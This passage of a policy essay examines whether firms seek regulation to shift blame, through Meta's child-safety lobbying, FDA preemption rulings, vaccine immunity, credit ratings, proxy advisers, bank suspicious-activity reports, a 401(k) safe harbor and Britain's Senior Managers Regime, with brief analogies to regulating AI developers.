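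The laws may also help Meta by drawing attention away from its feeds. Heather Andrews, a Utah activist who opposes the laws, complained to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that none of the bills targeted the algorithms she considered most harmful to children. She and her co-leader said that neither Apple nor Google had funded their group. Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) made a similar criticism of what it called Meta's preferred bill in Congress, saying it would let apps avoid protecting children proactively. Auchincloss's own bill would require apps to act on a single anonymous age signal. Weaver described keeping awkward issues off the agenda as a way for politicians to avoid blame, and a debate about app stores could likewise help Meta avoid blame for its feeds.

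### The decisions Meta wanted to keep

Zuckerberg later became less enthusiastic about outside judgment. On January 7, 2025, four years after Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely, he announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead write and rate notes on misleading posts, as they did on X. Meta also relaxed its rules about topics such as immigration and gender. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that were pressing American companies to censor more.

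In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wanted governments to set baselines for what platforms should prohibit, but in 2025, 13 days before Trump returned to office, he treated much of that kind of regulation as censorship. Political timing explains this reversal better than any lasting view about who should judge speech. Market power explains little of it, since any platform could drop its fact-checkers.

Blame displacement may still have been part of the motive. Meta had paid outsiders to judge whether posts were true, but conservatives blamed Meta for the results anyway. Meta then blamed the fact-checkers and gave the task to its users, who are too numerous and scattered for anyone to hold responsible. If Meta wanted to shift blame, it did not much care who received it. A government was one option, but it became less attractive once the new administration disliked the rules Meta had been enforcing.

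Meta's record on legislation is just as uneven. Meta belongs to NetChoice, a trade association that opposes all age verification laws, regardless of which company has to check ages. In July 2025 NetChoice had ten active lawsuits over such laws, including some that Meta favored. Loeb & Loeb's survey a year later covers challenges to social media laws in about a dozen states. Many of these laws would require the platforms themselves to check ages or obtain parental consent. Meta cannot control everything its trade associations do. It tried and failed to persuade another one, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to stop opposing the app store bills, and that association later challenged the Texas law.

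Meta's lawsuits are better evidence of what it wants. In November 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits to block a California law meant to protect children under 16 from endless scrolling and addictive feeds, according to Euronews' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California to block kids social media law* (2026). The law would limit how Meta can use its feeds to hold people's attention, and Meta makes its money by selling that attention to advertisers.

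On child safety, Meta has acted as a company trying to avoid blame would. It wants app stores to determine users' ages, is suing to keep control of its feeds, and lobbied for a Utah law with a safe harbor for developers. A company that only wanted to save money would do much the same, but would have less reason to care about the safe harbor.

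## Drug makers and government approval

American drug companies have needed the government's permission to sell a new drug since 1938, but approval alone has usually removed very little of their liability. They have escaped lawsuits mainly when Congress barred the suits or when federal rules prevented them from changing what they sold.

### How approval divides the work

A drug company designs the drug, pays for the clinical trials and drafts a label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The label is a document for doctors, much longer than the sticker on a bottle, that covers what the drug treats, how to give it and what harm it can do. The FDA approves its exact wording, so the label records the official judgment about when the drug's benefits justify its risks.

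Justice John Paul Stevens traced the history of this system in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Under the 1938 law, the FDA could reject an unsafe drug, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress moved the burden of proof to the company, which had to show that its drug was safe and effective. From then on, companies could sell a new drug only after officials approved it, which gave the public someone in government to blame.

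Disasters prompted the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962. A liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and thalidomide later caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Drug companies were not looking for someone to take the blame, so the origins of drug approval are no evidence for blame displacement. The industry's later requests are more revealing, because by then companies already had approval and wanted something more.

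Congress had left injured patients free to sue. An early draft of the 1938 law would have given them a federal right to damages, but witnesses said this was unnecessary because patients could already sue under state law. The 1962 amendments overrode state law only where there was a "direct and positive conflict" with federal law. For decades, patients could win lawsuits against a company even if it had sold a drug exactly as the FDA had approved it.

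### What approval was worth in court

Congress treated medical devices differently. A 1976 law required approval for the riskiest ones and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* describes how Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters ruptured in his coronary artery during heart surgery. It also notes that the law restricts a manufacturer's freedom to change a device after approval. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) explained that Medtronic would have had to depart from the design and warnings the FDA had approved to satisfy the Riegels' claim.

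In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by 8 to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that approval blocks, including negligent design, testing, labeling and marketing, if they would demand more than the FDA did. Defenders of this rule argue that a jury sees the person a device has hurt but not the people it has helped. The protection covers only devices that have passed the FDA's full review. Most devices reach the market through a cheaper process, called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Patients can still sue the makers of those devices.

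The following year the Court considered a brand-name drug. Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an antinausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and doctors amputated first her hand and then her forearm. Phenergan's label warned of gangrene but not specifically about this method of injection, even though using a drip would have removed almost all the risk. Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because the clinic had already settled.

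Wyeth raised a compliance defense and argued that federal law preempted the suit. It said a jury should not be able to call the label inadequate because the FDA had approved it. The Supreme Court took Wyeth to be suggesting that the FDA, rather than the company, had primary responsibility for the label. This was a clear attempt to displace blame, and the Court rejected it 6 to 3. FDA rules allowed a company to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterward, so Wyeth could have acted. Stevens wrote that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times." Wyeth might still have won with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning, but the trial court found that neither the company nor the agency had given the question more than passing attention.

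There was evidence that the assistant gave Levine more than the recommended dose and kept injecting after she complained of pain. The jury still held Wyeth liable, and 45 years of FDA approval did not reduce what the company owed. In the earlier model, Wyeth's retained share of legal liability was therefore about 1.

Makers of generic drugs fared much better. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had prescriptions for Reglan, a stomach drug, but their pharmacists gave them generic versions. After several years, both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies found it in up to 29% of patients who took the drug for that long. The women argued that state law required the generic makers to use a stronger warning, but federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held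 5–4 that the companies could not obey both laws, so federal law prevailed.

The FDA thought the companies should at least have asked it for a better label. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that such a request would only have started a "Mouse Trap game," in which the agency and the brand-name manufacturer would both have had to act before the label could change. The test was what a company could do independently. Thomas conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them Reglan itself, and he acknowledged the "unfortunate hand" that federal regulation had dealt them. Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so the ruling affected most of the drugs Americans take.

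Karen Bartlett then tried a different argument, claiming that the design of sulindac, a generic pain reliever, was defective. According to Faegre Drinker (2013), she took the drug and developed a skin reaction that left her badly disfigured and nearly blind. A jury awarded her more than $21 million. The manufacturer could not change the active ingredient without making a different drug, and it could not change the label. A federal appeals court reasoned that the manufacturer could still have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling sulindac. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning 5 to 4 in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), explaining that its earlier cases had never required a company to stop acting altogether to satisfy both laws. One dissent objected that federal drug law and state liability had long worked together to protect consumers.

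In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 patients said that Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, had caused their thigh bones to break. Merck had proposed a warning about fractures, but the FDA had rejected its wording. The Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, should decide whether the FDA would have refused an adequate warning, and sent the case back to the lower courts. To win, a company has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the warning. A company can therefore blame the regulator's refusal only if it has been open with the regulator. Similarly, the mock jurors in the baseball bat case were angry that the manufacturer had kept test data from officials.

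### Pesticides and the 2026 ruling

John Durnell of St. Louis said years of using the weed killer Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the award 7 to 2, according to News From The States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* quotes the majority's conclusion that the EPA's decision was a federal requirement, which state lawsuits could not alter.

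The justices split across ideological lines. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, lists the liberal justices Sonia Sotomayor and Kagan in the majority, while the conservative Neil Gorsuch joined Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent. The decision was a major victory for Bayer, Monsanto's owner. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) describes the company as struggling to resolve thousands of similar suits.

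The six rulings mostly follow a pattern, in which companies have the most protection where they have the least freedom to act differently.

| Ruling | Product | Could the company make the change on its own? | Result for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegel (2008) | Fully reviewed device | No | Suit barred |
| Levine (2009) | Brand-name drug | Yes | Award upheld |
| Mensing (2011) | Generic drug | No | Suit barred |
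| Bartlett (2013) | Generic drug | No | Award lost |
| Albrecht (2019) | Brand-name drug | Yes, unless a fully informed FDA had refused | Returned to lower courts |
| Durnell (2026) | Pesticide | Not without the EPA's approval | Award lost |

Durnell's case fits the pattern less well than the others. The Missouri appeals court had pointed out that Monsanto could have given the EPA reasons for changing the label. According to FindLaw, it apparently never did. A brand-name drug company that had made so little effort would probably have lost. The difference was that Congress had written an explicit preemption clause for pesticides, as it had for devices. The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which have similar clauses. Prescription drugs have no such clause, so Levine's case still governs them.

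A frontier developer under ordinary pre-release approval would look more like Wyeth than like a generic drug company. It can add a filter, restrict an account or retrain a model without permission, so a court could find that it should have. A regulator could reduce that freedom by letting the developer sell only the exact version the regulator had approved. This would strengthen the developer's defense but also stop it from quickly fixing a dangerous fault. A developer that wanted protection without giving up control of its product would need a statute that explicitly granted that protection, as some proposed AI safe harbors would.

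### What the industry asked for

Drug companies had sought that kind of protection for years. In 2006 the FDA gave them some of it in the preamble to a new labeling rule, where it said that state lawsuits over warnings threatened its role. The agency had previously regarded such suits as a useful addition to its work. In Levine's case, the Supreme Court gave the new statement no deference because the FDA had not invited comments on the question, had not properly explained its change of position and had contradicted the evidence of what Congress wanted.

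Trade associations for both brand-name and generic drug companies filed briefs supporting Wyeth. Forty-seven states supported Levine, as did a former FDA commissioner and a group of *New England Journal of Medicine* editors and authors. The Bush administration also supported Wyeth, but less than three years later, the Obama administration supported the patients suing the generic manufacturers. A company that hopes regulation will shield it from liability cannot count on the regulator's cooperation from one administration to the next.

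Michigan was one of the three states that did not support Levine. In 1995 its legislature had given drug companies the broadest immunity in the country, protecting them from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. Patients could still sue if the company had bribed the agency or withheld information from it. But in 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could use these exceptions only if the federal government had found wrongdoing, so the exceptions had little practical value. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, which shows that a legislature can withdraw this kind of protection while a company's products are still in use.

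Vaccine manufacturers had a stronger argument for protection. In the early 1980s, parents increasingly blamed a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. They filed nine suits against its manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Production problems at Lederle in 1984 led to shortages.

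Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now take their claims to a special federal court first and do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax on vaccines, currently 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards. A million doses of a vaccine against three diseases therefore raise $2.25 million, enough for nine awards of $250,000, the amount the act provides for a death. Families may reject the court's decision and sue the manufacturer, but the act limits what they can sue over.

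The Supreme Court enforced those limits in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby, after a dose of the whooping cough vaccine in 1992. The special court rejected her claim, and her parents sued, arguing that the company could have designed a safer vaccine. The justices ruled 6 to 2 that the act barred all claims about a vaccine's design. Manufacturers can still be liable for contaminated doses or inadequate warnings. Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make sure that companies adopted safer designs as science advanced.

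The 1986 act is weak evidence for blame displacement, because fear of bankruptcy is enough to explain the companies' behavior. Some gave up sales by ceasing to make the vaccine, which is stronger evidence of that fear than a complaint to Congress. The act also spread the cost of injuries among everyone who bought vaccines, much as insurance would, rather than making the FDA pay. Unlike the preemption rulings, it gave injured families another way to seek compensation. It did not end public suspicion. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, had long argued that immunity took away the companies' reason to make vaccines safe.

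Wyeth's argument in Levine's case is better evidence because the company said that the FDA had made the decision, not that lawsuits would force Wyeth to stop selling Phenergan.

### Whether protection made companies less careful

If Sotomayor was right, companies should take more risks once patients cannot sue them. Medical devices are the best test, because the Riegel decision suddenly protected some devices and not others. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after the decision, approvals rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Companies evidently responded to the change in liability. This finding alone does not show that patients were worse off, because companies might have become careless or might have introduced useful devices that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market.

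In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They combined the companies' FDA applications with records of large groups of lawsuits that federal courts handled together. After Riegel, litigation against fully reviewed devices fell compared with litigation against high-risk devices that went through the cheaper process. The decision worked as its supporters intended, although lawyers looked for ways around it, such as claiming that a device was badly made rather than badly designed.

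The companies applied to introduce new devices less often while they were being sued. In a year without active lawsuits, a company had a 37% chance of applying to introduce at least one new device in a product category where it faced suits at some point. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category also introduced fewer devices, but the drop was half as large. Applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo suspect that some companies delayed safer designs, which liability is supposed to encourage, because a plaintiff's lawyer might use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

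Yet the devices that companies introduced during and after litigation appear to have been safer. Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers reported fewer problems with them, and a smaller share of those reports involved injuries or deaths. Companies also applied for more safety-related patents during the suits. Galasso and Luo identified these by searching 114,000 patents for words such as "reliable" and "failure," and found about 7,500. The reports are weaker evidence than the patents because nobody knew how many patients had used each device. Doctors might also have avoided treating their sickest patients with types of devices that were facing lawsuits.

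If lawsuits make devices safer and Riegel reduced lawsuits, immunity may have harmed some patients. This is an inference, because Galasso and Luo did not test whether fully reviewed devices became more dangerous after 2008. In an earlier study that supports this inference, they found that companies patented fewer medical devices when states reduced doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less need for technology that would help them avoid mistakes.

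But liability can also fall on a company that earns too little from a product to bear it. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation there fell sharply. This supports the vaccine manufacturers' claim that lawsuits can drive companies out of a market, though ordinary device suits did not have so large an effect.

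Galasso and Luo also found that a regulator can protect companies by keeping information to itself. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let companies report problems with about 100 types of device in quarterly summaries, which it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way, compared with 8.2 million in its public database. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the unpublished ones did not. The FDA gave a technical reason for not publishing them, and the companies seem to have used the system mainly to save work, since products with more deaths and injuries had fewer unpublished reports. Still, these companies faced fewer lawsuits than they would have if the FDA had published the reports, although no court or legislature had decided to give them that protection.

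### Other reasons to want a strong FDA

A drug company could support strict approval rules even if it expected no relief from blame. Patients cannot judge whether a pill is safe, and few would take a new one on the manufacturer's word. Galasso and Luo report that research on coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, found that stricter quality requirements encouraged doctors to use them by easing concerns about quality.

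The earlier model of pre-release approval left out this benefit, and in that model a company that kept all the blame was worse off with approval. The company would break even if approval made customers trust the product enough to raise its value from 100 to about 118. Trust could explain why companies value the FDA's judgment even though, as Wyeth discovered, it does not protect them in court.

Established companies may also like approval because it is expensive. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe had discouraged new drugs. Fewer new drugs mean less competition for those already on sale. Generic manufacturers faced the same rules as everyone else until 1984, when Congress let them rely on the brand-name company's trials. This made it much cheaper to compete with brand-name companies, while the FDA's approval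 of their own drugs remained as demanding as before. But other research on devices suggests that the first company to bring a new type of product to the FDA may be at a disadvantage, because neither the company nor the agency yet knows what evidence will be enough.

Drug makers' wish to win customers' trust and gain an advantage over new companies explains their support for approval, but not the briefs supporting Wyeth. Customers do not trust a drug more because they cannot sue its manufacturer, and immunity for every approved drug would help new companies as well as old ones. Drug companies already had the credibility of FDA approval when they asked the courts to treat that approval as settling whether they were liable.

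## Finance and the use of officially recognized judgments

Financial regulators have often given companies protection close to what Wyeth failed to win in court, by announcing in advance that a company can meet a duty by relying on a recognized judgment or following a recognized procedure. The judgment often comes from a private business rather than a government agency. Relying on someone else's judgment also saves work, so a company may do it only to cut costs, not to avoid blame.

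### Credit ratings before and after 2008

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and AAA is usually the highest. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American securities markets, began letting brokers keep less capital in reserve against bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Rules for banks, insurers and money market funds used ratings in similar ways. These rules did not protect investors from lawsuits, but a fund manager who lost money on AAA bonds could tell clients that an officially recognized agency had called them safe.

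Ratings also saved investors the trouble of studying each bond, though some studied the bonds anyway. An American life insurer needed about $400,000 of capital to hold $100 million of bonds rated from AAA to A, and about $1.3 million to hold the same amount of BBB bonds. The economists Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found in 2015 that insurers favored the bonds with the highest yields, and therefore the most risk, within each of these capital categories. Those insurers had looked beyond the rating, so they were not using it only to save effort. They were most likely seeking profit, since a riskier bond in the same category paid more and required no extra capital. The rating would still have helped them defend the purchase if it went wrong.

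Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings to huge amounts of debt backed by home loans. The issuers paid for these ratings and could take their business to another agency. According to the federal commission that investigated the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies took a large part of the public blame, some of which investors had shifted to them, but investors still bore most of the losses. In 2015, Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle federal and state claims that it had inflated its ratings.

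The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge creditworthiness. The SEC (2010) had already proposed to stop using ratings to decide which issuers of asset-backed securities qualified for a faster sale process. These securities are bonds that an issuer repays from a pool of loans, such as car loans. The SEC's final rule, in 2014, replaced the opinion of outside rating agencies with several other conditions, including a certification signed by the issuer's own chief executive.

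Investors kept using ratings anyway, and many private investment contracts still refer to them. Convenience probably explains much of this. A manager may also find it easier to explain a loss on a bond that everyone else considered safe.

### The agencies refuse to be liable

Dodd-Frank also let investors sue recognized rating agencies under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 allows suits against experts, such as accountants, who agreed to let an issuer use their work in a registration statement, the document an issuer files before selling securities to the public. Hamilton (2011) notes that the SEC had exempted recognized rating agencies from this liability for 28 years. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption on July 22, 2010. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that an issuer then needed an agency's consent to include its rating, and that an agency that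 consented became liable for material errors.

Four agencies, including Standard & Poor's and Moody's, withdrew their ratings from these documents. Issuers then couldn't comply with another SEC rule, which required them to disclose a rating if the sale depended on getting one. Ford's lending company pulled a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

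The SEC relented on the day the exemption ended. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, announced that issuers could leave ratings out of their registration statements for six months. Ford then went ahead with its sale. Chapman and Cutler report that a second letter continued the relief in November, and it was still in place in January 2013. The Massachusetts Attorney General, Martha Coakley, objected that Congress had ended the exemption because it expected the rating agencies to become liable. She favored a "duty of competence" for them.

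The agencies kept rating bonds, and investors could find the ratings elsewhere. Printing a finished rating in one more document takes no effort, so the agencies were evidently avoiding liability. They might have had to work more carefully to be able to defend themselves in court, but only because they would have been liable.

An investor who wants to pass blame to an expert therefore has to find one willing to accept it. AI developers could have the same trouble with outside evaluators, who might agree to test a model but refuse to certify it if they had to pay for mistakes. If the law required a certificate before release, their refusal would stop releases, and the government would be under pressure to exempt either the evaluators from liability or the developers from the requirement.

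### Following a proxy adviser

Fund managers vote at company meetings on behalf of the people whose money they invest. Proxy advisers, the largest of which are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, sell them recommendations on how to vote. In 2003 the SEC required managers to have policies for voting in their clients' interest. It was worried about conflicts of interest, such as a manager supporting a company's executives because the company was also a client. A manager could show that a vote was free of such a conflict by following a policy based on an independent adviser's recommendations.

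SEC staff made this easier in two 2004 letters. In the first, they said that an adviser could generally count as independent even if it also sold advice to the companies whose votes it judged. In the second, they let managers review an adviser's general procedures for handling conflicts of interest instead of checking each vote for a conflict.

In 2016, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen compared companies just above and just below a cutoff that ISS used to choose which ones to examine closely. They found that ISS's opposition to an executive pay plan reduced shareholder support by about 25 percentage points. This shows that managers follow ISS's advice, but it doesn't show why they do.

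Saving effort could easily be the whole reason managers follow proxy advisers. A manager with shares in 3,000 companies that each hold ten votes a year has to vote 30,000 times. At 15 minutes a vote, that is 7,500 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs. Any benefit from voting well is shared with all the other shareholders, including competing funds. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, said in a January 2026 speech that many managers use an adviser's recommendations as default instructions, and that people know how much effort it takes to override a default. The speech appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

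The SEC's staff withdrew both letters in 2018. If managers had mainly wanted legal protection, we would expect them to have relied on proxy advisers less afterward, but the advisers remained influential. This favors the explanation that managers used them to save effort, though not decisively, because the SEC's 2003 statement about independent advice remained in effect.

Regulators have changed their minds about proxy advice several times since. The SEC tightened its rules for advisers in 2020 and loosened them in 2022. K&L Gates' *Proxy Wars* describes similar reversals at the Labor Department, which regulates voting by private pension plans. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to reconsider its rules again. The order, the White House's *Protecting American Investors*, directed the agency to enforce antifraud law against material misstatements in voting recommendations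 and to consider requiring some advisers to register with it. Morrison Foerster's *White House Issues Executive Order on Proxy Advisory Firm Oversight* notes that the order did not itself change the law.

In his January speech, Daly invited managers to rethink the assumption that they must "vote all proxies," according to LexBlog. A manager who doesn't have to vote has no decision to make or to hand to an adviser. The same month, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using proxy advisers for American votes and began using its own AI system. If managers relied on advisers mostly to save work, software that does the work should make them less dependent on advisers. But JPMorgan may also have been responding to political pressure.

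### Reporting too much

Banks in the United States must tell the government about transactions they suspect are money laundering. Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, but a bank that fails to report a suspicious transaction may have to pay a large fine. Filing a report leaves the government to decide whether to investigate, and the bank can say afterward that it gave a warning.

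*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that know more than the government about which transactions are suspicious. The government uses their reports to choose what to investigate. If the fines for failing to report are too high, banks also report transactions that they think are probably innocent, and the government can no longer learn much from the reports.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the steps. Let p be the chance that a transaction is laundering, c the cost of filing a report, and F the fine the bank can expect if it fails to report a case of laundering. The bank reports when the expected fine is larger than the cost of filing:

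pF > c, or p > c ÷ F

Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to file. The bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 50,000 with a 0.2% chance. The reports all look alike to investigators, who have time to check 100 of them.

| Expected fine (F) | Bank reports if p is above | Number of reports | Share that are laundering | Cases found in 100 checks |
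|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 9% | 9 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 51,100 | 0.4% | Fewer than 1 |

In the example, the highest fine makes the bank report all 200 cases of laundering, but investigators find almost none of them. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. With an expected fine of $10,000, a fee of $900 would raise the total cost of a report to $1,000, and the bank would again report only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

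Takáts found real-world evidence consistent with the model. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found more encouraging evidence about enforcement in Italy, where they compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible because a bank that has been neglecting its duties can file more good reports, while one that already reports every serious suspicion can only add weaker ones.

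American banks and other financial businesses, including casinos and money transfer companies, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank that only wanted to save effort would file as few as it could, so needless reports are a sign that banks are trying to avoid penalties. However, once a bank's software has flagged a transaction, filing a report may be less work than investigating properly and writing down why the transaction seemed innocent. In October 2025 regulators reminded banks that no rule required them to document a decision not to file, which should make it easier not to file.

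If AI developers faced heavy penalties for failing to report a danger, they might likewise send a regulator every odd test result, then say after an accident that they had told the regulator.

### A safe harbor for retirement plans

In most American workplaces, retirement saving now means a 401(k) plan. The employer chooses a menu of investments, but the workers bear any losses. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires whoever chooses the menu to act prudently. Workers can sue if they think the choices were careless or the fees too high.

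A St. Louis lawyer, Jerome Schlichter, pioneered these suits in 2006 and has won more than $750 million in settlements, according to Bloomberg's *The Lawyer Gearing Up for a Fight on Private Equity in 401(k)s* (2026). Other lawyers followed, and workers filed almost 450 suits over fees and forfeited savings between 2020 and September 2025. The United States has about 800,000 of these plans, so workers filed roughly one suit for every 1,800 plans. Large employers faced a much higher risk, since most suits targeted plans with more than $500 million.

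Employers responded by avoiding unusual investments. Lynn Dudley of the American Benefits Council, which represents employers with retirement plans, told Bloomberg, "The less you do, the less likely you are to be sued." Workers get the gains if a risky investment does well, but the employer may be sued if it does badly. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies and are hard to value or sell, were therefore rare in these plans.

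Bloomberg Law's *White House Readies Order to Bring Private Equity to 401(k)s* (2025) described months of lobbying by the private equity industry for a share of roughly $12.5 trillion in retirement savings. *Expose the Heist*, from CEPR, a think tank critical of the industry, adds that the firms also sought protection for employers who feared lawsuits. The firms were asking the government to shield employers, their customers, from blame so that they would buy. Kiel (2026), in *Wall Street Wants to Change the Rules for Your 401(k)*, names the country's largest employers as supporters who wanted to avoid class actions, and Dudley's group asked the Labor Department to clarify how courts should review employers' decisions.

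In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Labor to clarify the duties of employers that offer such investments. Its proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), followed in March. The department said that it wanted to reduce "litigation risk" and that discretion belonged to employers, not to "opportunistic trial lawyers." Under the proposal, courts should presume that an employer acted prudently if it thoroughly considered six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, complexity and a benchmark for comparison.

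Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* that the Department of Labor issued the final 401(k) rule on December 8, 2026, and weakened the protection somewhat. The final rule drops the presumption but still provides that an employer's judgment "shall be entitled to deference." An employer must also make a reasonable judgment and act on it. Critics had warned that the proposal would reduce prudence to ticking boxes. The rule takes effect 65 days after publication and does not apply to earlier decisions.

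The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, welcomed the rule, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement Plan Investments* (2026). Schlichter asked why such a good investment would need "a litigation shield." The department had received more than 47,000 public comments, but Almazora cites reports that nearly 12,000 of the supportive ones may have been fabricated, so the comments are a poor guide to how many people wanted the change.

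To add private equity and claim this kind of safe harbor, an employer has to examine six factors and should keep evidence that it did. An employer that only wanted to save effort would stay with ordinary funds. Employers that asked for the rule were offering to do extra work in return for less liability, which fits blame displacement better than laziness. They could still hand off part of that work, because the proposal let employers rely on outside experts. Cost may also have mattered, since the department expects the rule to save $746.2 million a year, or about $930 per plan if every plan shared equally.

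Surveys are mixed on how much fear of lawsuits held employers back. In InvestmentNews' *Employers ready for private market investments in DC plans*, 96% of 205 plan administrators said they would probably add private investments if the government clarified its guidance, though a survey answer doesn't commit them to doing so. Financial Planning's *Plan sponsors signal cautious interest in private markets* reports that employers also worried about higher costs, and that fewer than 5% of plans had changed the manager of their target-date funds in the past year. Advisers told PLANADVISER that a safe harbor would not lead to widespread adoption. If few employers add private investments once the rule is in force, fear of blame was a smaller obstacle than they claimed.

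The protection may also be less secure than it looks. PitchBook's *How Safe Is the 401(k) Safe Harbor?* (2026) predicted that the proposal would make employers less likely to lose lawsuits but would not stop workers from filing them. Judges need not accept the department's view of prudence. Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, though the agency's reasoning may persuade them. Employers may get more help from the Supreme Court. In October 2026 it heard a case about Intel's retirement plan, and Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reported that several justices wanted workers who sue over poor returns to offer a meaningful comparison with other funds.

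### Naming the person responsible

Britain tried the opposite approach after the financial crisis and a scandal in which banks rigged an important interest rate. Regulators had struggled to punish executives because committees had made many of the decisions. In 2013, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall."

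The Senior Managers Regime, which began on March 7, 2016, makes a named executive responsible for each important part of a bank's business. A written statement sets out that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the executive, but only if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive can delegate the work but remains responsible for overseeing it.

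Relying on a supplier's judgment did not protect Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, from a fine. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out of their accounts. Another company in the same banking group had built and was running the system. Regulators decided that Abarca had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready, and in 2023 they fined him £81,620.

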